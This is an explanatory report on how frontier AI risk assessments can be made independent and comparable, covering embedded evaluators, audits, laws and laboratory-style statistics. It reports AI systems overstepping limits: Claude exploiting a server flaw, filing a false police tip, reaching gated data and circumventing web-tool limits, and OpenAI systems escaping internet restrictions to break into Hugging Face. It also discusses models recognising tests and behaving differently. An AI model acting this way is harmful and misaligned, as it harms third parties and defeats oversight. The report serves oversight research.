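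The leaderboard's operators disputed the analysis. They said it was not unfair for some developers to submit more versions than others, because any developer could submit more. They also thought it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased systems that the public could not try. This second point is a reasonable argument against ranking private versions beside public ones, but a weaker one against disclosing how many versions a company tested. Readers need that number to interpret the winning score.

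Luck alone can produce a considerable advantage. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the released version would correct the advantage due to luck, but not any gain from learning the voters' tastes.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer may prefer a low score. The same method would then favour the least alarming result and understate the model's capability instead of overstating it. The leaderboard study shows that private testing can distort a public comparison even when every published score is genuine, but it is not evidence that developers select results this way for dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite the study when they argue that outsiders need stable access to the same version of a model, so that they can repeat a result the developer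 has selected.

### How Anthropic reported its own incidents

Outsiders may learn about a problem only because the developer looks for it and discloses it. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

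Anthropic published this disclosure outside its usual schedule of system cards and risk reports. Without it, the affected organisations might never have understood what had happened. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam. They had had it since July but did not know that an AI system had sent it.

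Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip never reached detectives, so the delay probably did little damage. A similar delay could matter much more if other evaluators were using the same system without knowing what it might do.

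Anthropic described the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. It did not name the organisations and gave less detail than usual, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the missing details readers have to rely on Anthropic's own judgement of how serious the cases were.

Anthropic's earlier search for hacking incidents shows how much a developer's findings can depend on where it looks. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, records of what the AI system did, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Preparing material for outside review by METR helped Anthropic notice them in August, and it found a fourth incident in them, dating from January.

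Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that the method can find familiar kinds of incident, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds, because an AI system reviewing the behaviour of models from its own family may overlook the same things they did.

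*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent more false tips, but it also makes the tests less like ordinary use, and an AI system may be able to tell the two apart more easily.

### When the AI system recognises a test

An AI system may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Flood model comparisons have no safeguard against this. They have never needed one, because installing a gauge does not affect how high a river rises.

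*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Apollo Research found low rates of deception in that system, but was concerned that this awareness might be part of the reason. A year later, Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a news site.

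OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that the two performed similarly on most alignment tests, which examine whether a system behaves as its developer intends. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these similar scores may mean the situation is getting worse, because evaluations are likely to become more misleading over time. The scores alone cannot show whether it is. If the newer system recognises more tests, an unchanged score could hide worse behaviour in real use, but awareness may also have had little effect on the results.

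A figure such as 41.1% is hard to interpret by itself. It counts visible signs of recognition, so it misses any test that the system recognised without mentioning it. It also does not measure how often the system changed its behaviour as a result, or how often it mistakes real work for a test, as Mythos 5 did.

Suppose a system recognises a share a of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate q when it recognises a test and at a rate p when it does not. The evaluator then observes:

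observed rate = a × q + (1 − a) × p

If p is 10%, q is zero and a is 41.1%, the evaluator will observe misbehaviour in 5.9% of tests. Four evaluators with equally recognisable tests would all get about the same rate, but their agreement would not make 5.9% a better estimate of how often the system misbehaves in real use. If a new version recognised 80% of the tests and was otherwise unchanged, the observed rate would fall to 2%, and the new version would appear almost three times as safe.

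This error would not cancel out in a comparison of two AI systems, because they may recognise tests at different rates. Its direction is also uncertain. A system that recognises a test may take more risks because nothing in it is real, in which case q is higher than p and the test exaggerates the danger.

OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem on September 9, when it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the system. People who use flood models likewise need to know which floods the developers used to tune them.

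### Why developers keep control

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and security is the strongest. An evaluator who can train a system further and examine its filters will learn how to get around its safeguards, and if that knowledge leaked, it could help attackers. Even the probabilities a system assigns to words can reveal details of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

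Unlike running a flood simulation, testing an AI model can directly cause harm. Claude entered real computers during tests that an outside partner had built, and Mythos 5 affected real people during a government institute's test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company has since deployed that blocks attempts to escape a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer can reasonably insist on similar precautions before it supplies a version without safeguards.

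Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. Test records might contain details about a pathogen or instructions for repeating a jailbreak. Developers can remove these details or show them only to evaluators with strong security, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the conclusion.

Developers also argue that their staff know their systems best, and people who built a system may know how to get more out of it. A comparison that left out the developer's own assessment could therefore miss the highest valid score. But familiarity does not guarantee good elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had omitted basic techniques from some of its tests.

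Outside testing is also expensive. Developers need staff to supervise it, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. Exact replication requires a nearly identical version of the system and complete records of the original test, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often difficult to provide. Evaluators have large costs too. One told Axios that a realistic test of attacks on unpublished software flaws would require buying information about them, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. An AI company suggested that its system could look for flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper, but the incidents of 2026 are a strong argument against doing so.

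Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, inspections at the company's offices and a staff member to coordinate the work. These methods still cost money, and some of the newer technical ones are not yet efficient enough for large AI systems. The developers' reasons justify close control over a system's internal workings and hazardous details, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding an overall result or leaving readers unsure which snapshot the evaluators tested.

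## Can outside access and audits restore independence?

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies offered to give up some of this control by bringing in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, usually at its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. This access can make an assessment much better informed. Embedding alone does not prevent evaluators from sharing the developer's errors, remove their stake in the result, or stop the developer from controlling their access.

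### What the companies promised

The offers followed a serious incident at OpenAI, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). During internal testing, some of OpenAI's AI systems got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished system could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

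Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to much less. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the leaders who called for embedded evaluators.

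Anthropic and OpenAI have already tried outside access on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence that outsiders can make different errors from a developer's own staff.

In July and August, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the AI system involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR and Redwood are separate institutions, but any gap in the records OpenAI supplied would have affected both.

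### Two sets of terms

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the Forum's letter, which sets five conditions. A developer should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. It should use several organisations and let them say how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of its own staff. Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and the developer should redact only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets, within a time limit. They also need protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Finally, they should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out similar assessments.

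The AI Evaluator Forum's condition about several evaluators comes closest to the design of a flood inter-comparison, but it asks for organisations "across a range of priority risk areas". A developer could meet it with one evaluator for biology and another for hacking, who would never disagree because they would be answering different questions.

OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants evaluators to examine safety claims, which are specific statements about an AI system that evidence can test. A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI expects several evaluators to divide the work by expertise.

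A safety claim gives evaluators something definite to disprove, but the developer writes the claim. If OpenAI claimed that its safeguards would stop a novice from carrying out a certain attack, an evaluator could correctly confirm this without considering what an expert could do. OpenAI's principles do not limit evaluators to testing its claims, since it also wants them to "identify risks we may have missed", but an evaluator with little time may not get much beyond the claims.

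The Forum and OpenAI both accept some redaction. OpenAI's principles also give developers time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it. This is sensible, since publishing a way around a safeguard too early could help attackers, but it can confuse comparisons. If one evaluator gets past a safeguard and OpenAI repairs it before another starts work, the second evaluator will report stronger protection. Each report therefore needs to give the date and version of the AI system tested.

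### OpenAI's first pilots

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, announced work with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether AI systems could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
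| Goodfire | The internal workings of AI systems during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

The topics overlap, but each organisation has a different question, so the pilots are more like several groups mapping neighbouring rivers than several groups mapping the same one. This may let them cover more issues, and a single organisation might not have the expertise to answer all four questions. But if Apollo concludes that OpenAI's safeguards would detect a disloyal AI system, the other reports may not show whether a different team would reach the same conclusion.

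Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce will be able to use a few AI systems, read their unedited reasoning and review selected tests. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

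Transluce controls what its report concludes, although OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about AI systems that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the Hugging Face incident involved internal systems. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so the board could learn of a danger that the public version omits.

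Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the pilot. The right serves a similar purpose to the table of skipped tests in the English flood benchmark.

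Several researchers think the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the people most likely to know about a problem from raising it.

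OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but they do not make the access employee-like, and Transluce says its own is not. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI saw the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, even an excellent report would support only a narrow conclusion.

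### Better informed, but still dependent

The pilots do little to make access independent. OpenAI picked the organisations, agreed the scope with each and can refuse further requests. A promise to report refusals makes this control visible and may make OpenAI more reluctant to use it, but it gives evaluators no way to see what OpenAI withholds.

Contracts can do more to limit an evaluator's stake in the result. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and office space. But Transluce hopes to build a larger programme of embedded work with AI developers, so it still has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its pilot looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. OpenAI might try to buy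 Goodfire again, so Goodfire could benefit from OpenAI's goodwill, whatever its researchers find.

Evaluators who can read training records and question engineers may find causes of errors that nobody could see from outside, but they may also adopt the developer's mistakes. Transluce, for example, will review OpenAI's tests and many records from earlier runs. If those tests never created a situation in which the AI system would deceive someone, the records will contain no deception for either organisation to find. Transluce can also use some of its own tests, which have a better chance of catching what OpenAI missed.

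### From embedded evaluators to auditors

Two proposals would turn such one-off agreements into regular scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify AI companies' safety and security claims, and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, with regulations and with the best practice in the industry. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and the AI systems it uses only internally.

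Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter, which the English flood benchmark could not do. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. An AI audit therefore may not carry the same assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

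Charnock and colleagues propose embedding evaluators permanently at a developer instead of having them visit occasionally. The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give reasons for refusing a request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and say whether any redaction materially affected the conclusions. The developer would then have to publish its plan for acting on the recommendations. If it failed to deal with a serious concern, the evaluators could take the matter to its board, and eventually to a government body.

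This proposal focuses on risks from a company's internal use of AI, such as agents that escape from a test environment. Evaluators would check whether the monitoring works, whether agents can get around security controls and whether the AI systems behave as intended. A separate team would still have to measure how much an AI system could help a criminal or a terrorist. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover more areas and to involve several organisations where necessary.

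Developers have some reason to be cautious about such deep access. Evaluators on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, and their findings could expose the company to lawsuits. Supervision, background checks and limits on what evaluators can take away would reduce the risk to trade secrets. Physical access can even be safer than remote access, because the most sensitive material does not have to leave the building.

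How auditors get hired is harder to fix. Flood model developers in Florida do not choose their inspectors, but an AI company that could choose among auditors could use the choice to get a favourable answer. Suppose five auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a certain danger, and their errors are independent. If the company could learn each auditor's preliminary view and hire the most reassuring one, the chance of a missed danger would be:

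1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If all five had to publish, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The auditors are equally competent in both cases. Real auditors' errors would probably overlap, which would make both figures less extreme, but the company's freedom to choose would still weaken the audits considerably.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between jobs at an AI company and an auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the US, would check the auditors' work. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be thorough even when the company would prefer otherwise. Many of the paper's contributors work for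 organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they too have an interest in how much auditing takes place.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up one common doubt about the new arrangements. METR and Redwood, for example, spent six days inside OpenAI but could not question the AI system they were investigating. An announcement that evaluators are working inside a company is therefore little evidence about the danger until they report what they examined and found. Supporters of embedding largely agree. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

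Badly designed assessments could also protect companies more than the public, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. Under such a law, a company can truthfully say it has passed an audit even if its practices have barely changed. One remedy is to let auditors look beyond what the company offers, including by choosing their own measures, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, also signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, so the objection is to poor design and not to outside assessment itself.

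The best evidence on whether companies act on outside findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. They identified 1,120 separate findings about leading AI systems and classed 211 as unfavourable and related to a possible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

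For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures show that the public can rarely verify a response, which is itself a serious weakness. But companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the findings, because a developer might fix a problem without mentioning who found it, particularly if an explanation would help attackers. The classification also involved judgement, and the study's first author, Stephen Casper, contributed to both proposals described above, so it would be useful for another team to classify the same reports.

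The Belfer Center researchers conclude that AI needs formal procedures, like those in the food, drug and transport industries, for responding to findings, checking repairs and following up. Florida's inspectors followed up in this way after finding storms missing from the public flood model.

### What does the law require?

European rules come closest to requiring a separate measurement. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Outsiders must therefore test the AI system rather than only read the developer's paperwork, but the code does not ensure that several of them answer the same question.

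Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, a measure that Charnock and colleagues list among the regulatory requirements for outside evaluation. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A third party must also audit each developer's compliance with that section of the measure every year. The developer's own declaration of compliance is therefore not enough, but the developer hires the auditor.

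At the federal level, the pilots depend on voluntary commitments. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presented its own as fulfilling commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, and notes that nobody was forcing the company to do anything. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on the most advanced AI systems, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law.

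The MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous AI systems. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This would improve independent access more than any of the pilots, because a company could not choose its evaluators or send them away. But if all the government evaluators used the same tests, their errors could still be closely related.

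### Checking compliance and measuring danger

An audit can check whether a company followed its own framework without measuring the danger a second time. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards if an AI system succeeds in at least 50% of simulated attacks. The developer runs the test as described, records a 40% success rate and keeps its existing safeguards. An auditor checks the records, finds no mistakes and reports that the company complied. A separate team with better tools might still get 70% from the same AI system, just as flood models that passed inspection in Florida produced widely different loss estimates.

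The two kinds of check also catch different mistakes. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. Half of these misses happen because staff don't follow the company's procedure, and half because the procedure is too weak. An ideal audit catches every failure to follow the procedure. A second team also has a 20% chance of missing the capability, but its errors are independent of the developer's.

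| Checks carried out | Chance that the capability goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Developer's assessment only | 20% |
| Developer's assessment and a compliance audit | 10% |
| Developer's assessment and a second measurement | 4% |
| All three | 2% |

The second measurement helps more than the audit in this example because it can compensate for a weak procedure. The advantage would shrink if the second team borrowed the developer's tests. If the team made exactly the same mistakes as the developer, its measurement would add nothing, and the audit would be more useful.

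An audit can also establish facts that further testing cannot. By examining internal records, auditors could check whether the promised safeguards are switched on, whether the company reported all its test runs, and whether the snapshot it gave evaluators matches the released version. In the earlier example, an auditor with access to the release records could have warned the 25 evaluators that they were testing the wrong version.

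## What would a sound comparison of AI risk assessments require?

An auditor can confirm from the release records that evaluators have the right version, but a sound comparison needs more. The eight steps in this table follow from the results of the flood comparisons and the AI exercises. Evaluators have tried some of these steps on AI systems, at least in part, and the others are inferences.

| Step | Tried on AI systems so far? |
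|---|---|
| A neutral organiser | Partly: institutes organised joint tests, but the leading ones also ran them |
| One snapshot with a verifiable fingerprint | Partly: three institutes tested the same public system, but a fingerprint for a private one is an inference |
| Deliberately different methods | Partly: American and British institutes used different tests, but not in order to measure the effect |
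| A common core of tests, then free choice | Partly: institutes began with shared settings and varied them one at a time |
| A record of elicitation effort | Yes, for prompts and settings |
| Results lodged before anyone sees the others' | For experts' estimates only; for capability tests it is an inference |
| Separate risk assessments from shared evidence | No, this is an inference |
| All results and refusals published | Partly: some evaluators working inside OpenAI have agreed to report refusals |

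### From the organiser to the published result

The organiser should be neither a developer nor one of the evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what each institute did in the government network's three joint exercises. In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the AI systems and built the tools for analysing the answers. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran and scored them. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automatic graders were least reliable, so the institute best placed to notice the graders' mistakes had little control over the grading. The published documents do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role, and Canada, a much richer country, had a similar one. Still, the finding is a good reason to let every evaluator run the AI system.

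A national metrology institute, which maintains a country's measurement standards, could organise the comparison. These institutes have long experience of comparing measurements, according to NPL's *National metrology institutes in artificial intelligence machine learning*, though they would need outside help with subjects such as hacking. NIST has a consortium on AI measurement, open to organisations that can contribute expertise, data or AI models. Developers could therefore join, so NIST would have to keep them out of the design and scoring.

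All the evaluators need to test the same snapshot of an AI system and have a way to verify that it is the same. Anyone who has the system's files can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the files changes. Evaluators of a private system never hold the files, so an inspector at the developer's offices would have to calculate one hash for the test version and another for the released version. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI reported that it had released the same version that went through its final round of testing. Matching hashes would let outsiders confirm a statement like this.

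Copies of an AI system with identical files can still perform differently. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a provider may weaken a system by compressing it or misconfiguring the software that runs it. Evaluators could check for this by asking the same small set of questions at the start and end of testing.

The organiser should choose evaluators whose methods differ where a mistake is most likely. Kohli's nine AI graders gave only about as much information as two independent ones would, so four evaluators who share a grader, a threat scenario and an outside contractor may add little to what one would provide. The organiser could ask applicants which graders, scenarios and contractors they use, and turn down those that duplicate each other.

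Disagreements between evaluators are harder to explain when their methods differ, so each evaluator should first run a common core of tests with the same settings. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on supposedly identical evaluations can vary by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers traced conflicting scores to differences in the code that ran and graded the test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) says that the repository's maintainers investigate any result that differs from a reference by more than 5%. They often have to investigate because the original researchers did not publish their exact settings.

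Once the core results agree, each evaluator can use its own tests and methods. Differences in their results are then more likely to come from these choices than from software faults. Comparing these results would show how much the answer depends on the whole approach, whereas Seah and colleagues report the effects of changing one element at a time.

Evaluators should record their prompts, tools, computing budget and staff time, because a low score may only mean that they put in less effort. NAAIMES also recommends recording the settings they tried and abandoned. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune the method and keeping the rest for the final score, so that tuning does not inflate the result.

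Each evaluator then submits its results to the organiser before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise discussion can pull them towards a shared answer, as it did within each of Murray and colleagues' groups. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that technical experts from the three institutes in its pilot met weekly to coordinate the testing and analysis. The meetings helped them find faults, but could also have led the institutes to align their results. If evaluators submit their results first and exchange logs afterwards, the organiser can publish any corrections beside the original scores.

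The steps so far would compare only tests. To compare risk assessments, each evaluator would write two judgements of the danger, one based on its own results and one based on everyone's, and submit both before any discussion. If the judgements converge once the evaluators share their evidence, differences between the tests probably caused the disagreement. If the judgements still differ, the evaluators probably disagree about attackers or safeguards. Mester and colleagues' crossed design follows the same logic.

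The organiser then publishes every result, along with the names of evaluators who withdrew and any requests the developer refused. A disclosure template like the one proposed for English flood models would make the methods easier to compare. If the developer refuses to supply a snapshot and no law requires it to, the organiser can at least publish the refusal.

### How laboratories check each other

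Testing laboratories already do much of this. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water may get consistent results that are all below the true value because its instrument is badly calibrated. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, which normally measure it by their usual methods and report their results by a deadline.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), international standard 17043, requires organisers of laboratory comparisons to be impartial, make sure the samples are stable, and take steps to prevent collusion and falsified results. Their reports must cover all participants. The standard also keeps the laboratories' identities confidential unless they agree otherwise. This rule would suit AI risk assessments poorly, because readers need to know whose judgement they are relying on.

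Organisers often score each laboratory with a z-score:

z = (x − X) ÷ s

Here x is the laboratory's result and X is the assigned value, which the organiser treats as correct. The accepted spread, s, is a standard deviation that the organiser can take from expert judgement, earlier rounds or the participants' own results. A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means that the laboratory should investigate.

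The network's pilot shows how this could work for AI. On the school mathematics test, the British and American scores averaged 95.6%. If that average were the assigned value and the accepted spread were 1.5 percentage points, Singapore's first score of 89.9% would have had a z-score of (89.9 − 95.6) ÷ 1.5, or −3.8. That would have flagged the fault, though not its cause. After the institutes corrected the setup, the z-score would have been 0.4.

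An assigned value is harder to choose for a dangerous capability. Laboratory organisers often know the right answer because they made the sample. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trait that researchers have planted in a system. Organisers can also use a certified reference material, and an older, openly available AI system that many groups have measured could play a similar role. Testing such a system would show whether an evaluator's setup works, but not whether the evaluator can find the full extent of a new system's capabilities. A third option is the participants' consensus, which is always available but may be wrong.

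Many risk assessments end in a rating, such as "low" or "high", instead of a number. ISO/IEC advises against z-scores for ratings, because the step from "low" to "medium" may not equal the step from "medium" to "high". Where traits were planted, the organiser could instead count how many each evaluator found and how often it raised a false alarm. The standard also mentions unscored trial rounds. The first AI comparison should probably be unscored, since nobody yet knows how much spread in the results is acceptable.

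### Runs, evaluators and snapshots

Suppose four evaluators, called Alder, Cedar, Elm and Oak, test an early snapshot and the released version of the invented AI system Heron. All four use the same simulated attacks but choose their own prompts and tools. Each evaluator tests each version in three runs of 300 attempts. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards when the success rate reaches 50%.

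| Evaluator | Early snapshot: three runs | Average | Released snapshot: three runs | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 24%, 26%, 28% | 26% | 33%, 39%, 36% | 36% | +10 |
| Cedar | 34%, 26%, 30% | 30% | 43%, 41%, 45% | 43% | +13 |
| Elm | 31%, 37%, 34% | 34% | 50%, 46%, 42% | 46% | +12 |
| Oak | 46%, 43%, 49% | 46% | 59%, 57%, 61% | 59% | +13 |

Another set of laboratory standards, ISO 5725, separates variation between runs from variation between laboratories. *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) gives the definitions, which amount to:

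s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The run-to-run variance, s_r², measures repeatability, or how much one evaluator's results vary when it repeats the same test. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², measures how much the evaluators differ. Their sum, the reproducibility variance s_R², measures how much single runs by different evaluators would vary.

In the example, the average variance of the three runs in each set is 8.9, so the run-to-run standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. For the released snapshot, the variance of the four evaluators' averages is 92.7. Chance variation between runs contributes 8.9 ÷ 3, or about 3.0, of this. The remaining 89.7 is the between-evaluator variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. The reproducibility variance is 89.7 + 8.9 = 98.6, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.9 points.

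An evaluator can use the run-to-run figure to judge whether a change in its own results is likely to be more than chance. Alder measured a change of 10 points between the snapshots, about four times the typical error of such a difference, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Real tests may vary more. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), an AI grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when researchers repeated them at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The paper counts a difference as an effect only if it exceeds the spread of the repeated runs.

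The between-evaluator figure shows how much a conclusion depends on who ran the test. If Alder had been the only evaluator, it could have published 36% with a narrow margin, and readers would have been confident that Heron was below the threshold. Readers who saw all four results would lose that confidence, because the average is 46%, with a typical error of almost 5 points, and Oak's score is above the threshold.

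Although the four evaluators disagreed about how capable the released version was, they all found it more capable than the earlier snapshot, by 10 to 13 points. Comparing snapshots this way works only if each evaluator tests both versions. Someone who compared Oak's early result of 46% with Alder's later result of 36% would conclude that Heron had become less capable.

The choice of assigned value affects which evaluators appear to have made a mistake. With an accepted spread of 5 points, the z-scores for the released snapshot are:

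| Evaluator | If X is the median, 44.5% | If X is the highest score, 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | −1.7 | −4.6 |
| Cedar | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| Elm | +0.3 | −2.6 |
| Oak | +2.9 | 0 |

If the organiser uses the median as the assigned value, only Oak receives a warning. But Oak may have had better tools, so the organiser should ask another evaluator to repeat Oak's method before scoring anyone. If the repeat confirms Oak's high score, that score is the better assigned value, and Alder and Cedar need to find out what they missed.

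Researchers who test AI systems do not always use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" in the same way. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "reproducibility" to mean how similar an AI system's answers are when researchers reword a question. GPT-5 scored 0.962 for reproducibility and 0.932 for repeatability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under ISO 5725, results from different laboratories cannot be more consistent than repeated runs in one laboratory, because the reproducibility variance includes the run-to-run variance. A common protocol would need to settle such definitions first.

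### Proposals for common standards

Several groups want AI evaluation to become more like laboratory measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the science of measurement as a research priority because current methods of assessing AI risk "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". Members of the government network agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but they did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. NIST still lists as an open question how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations.

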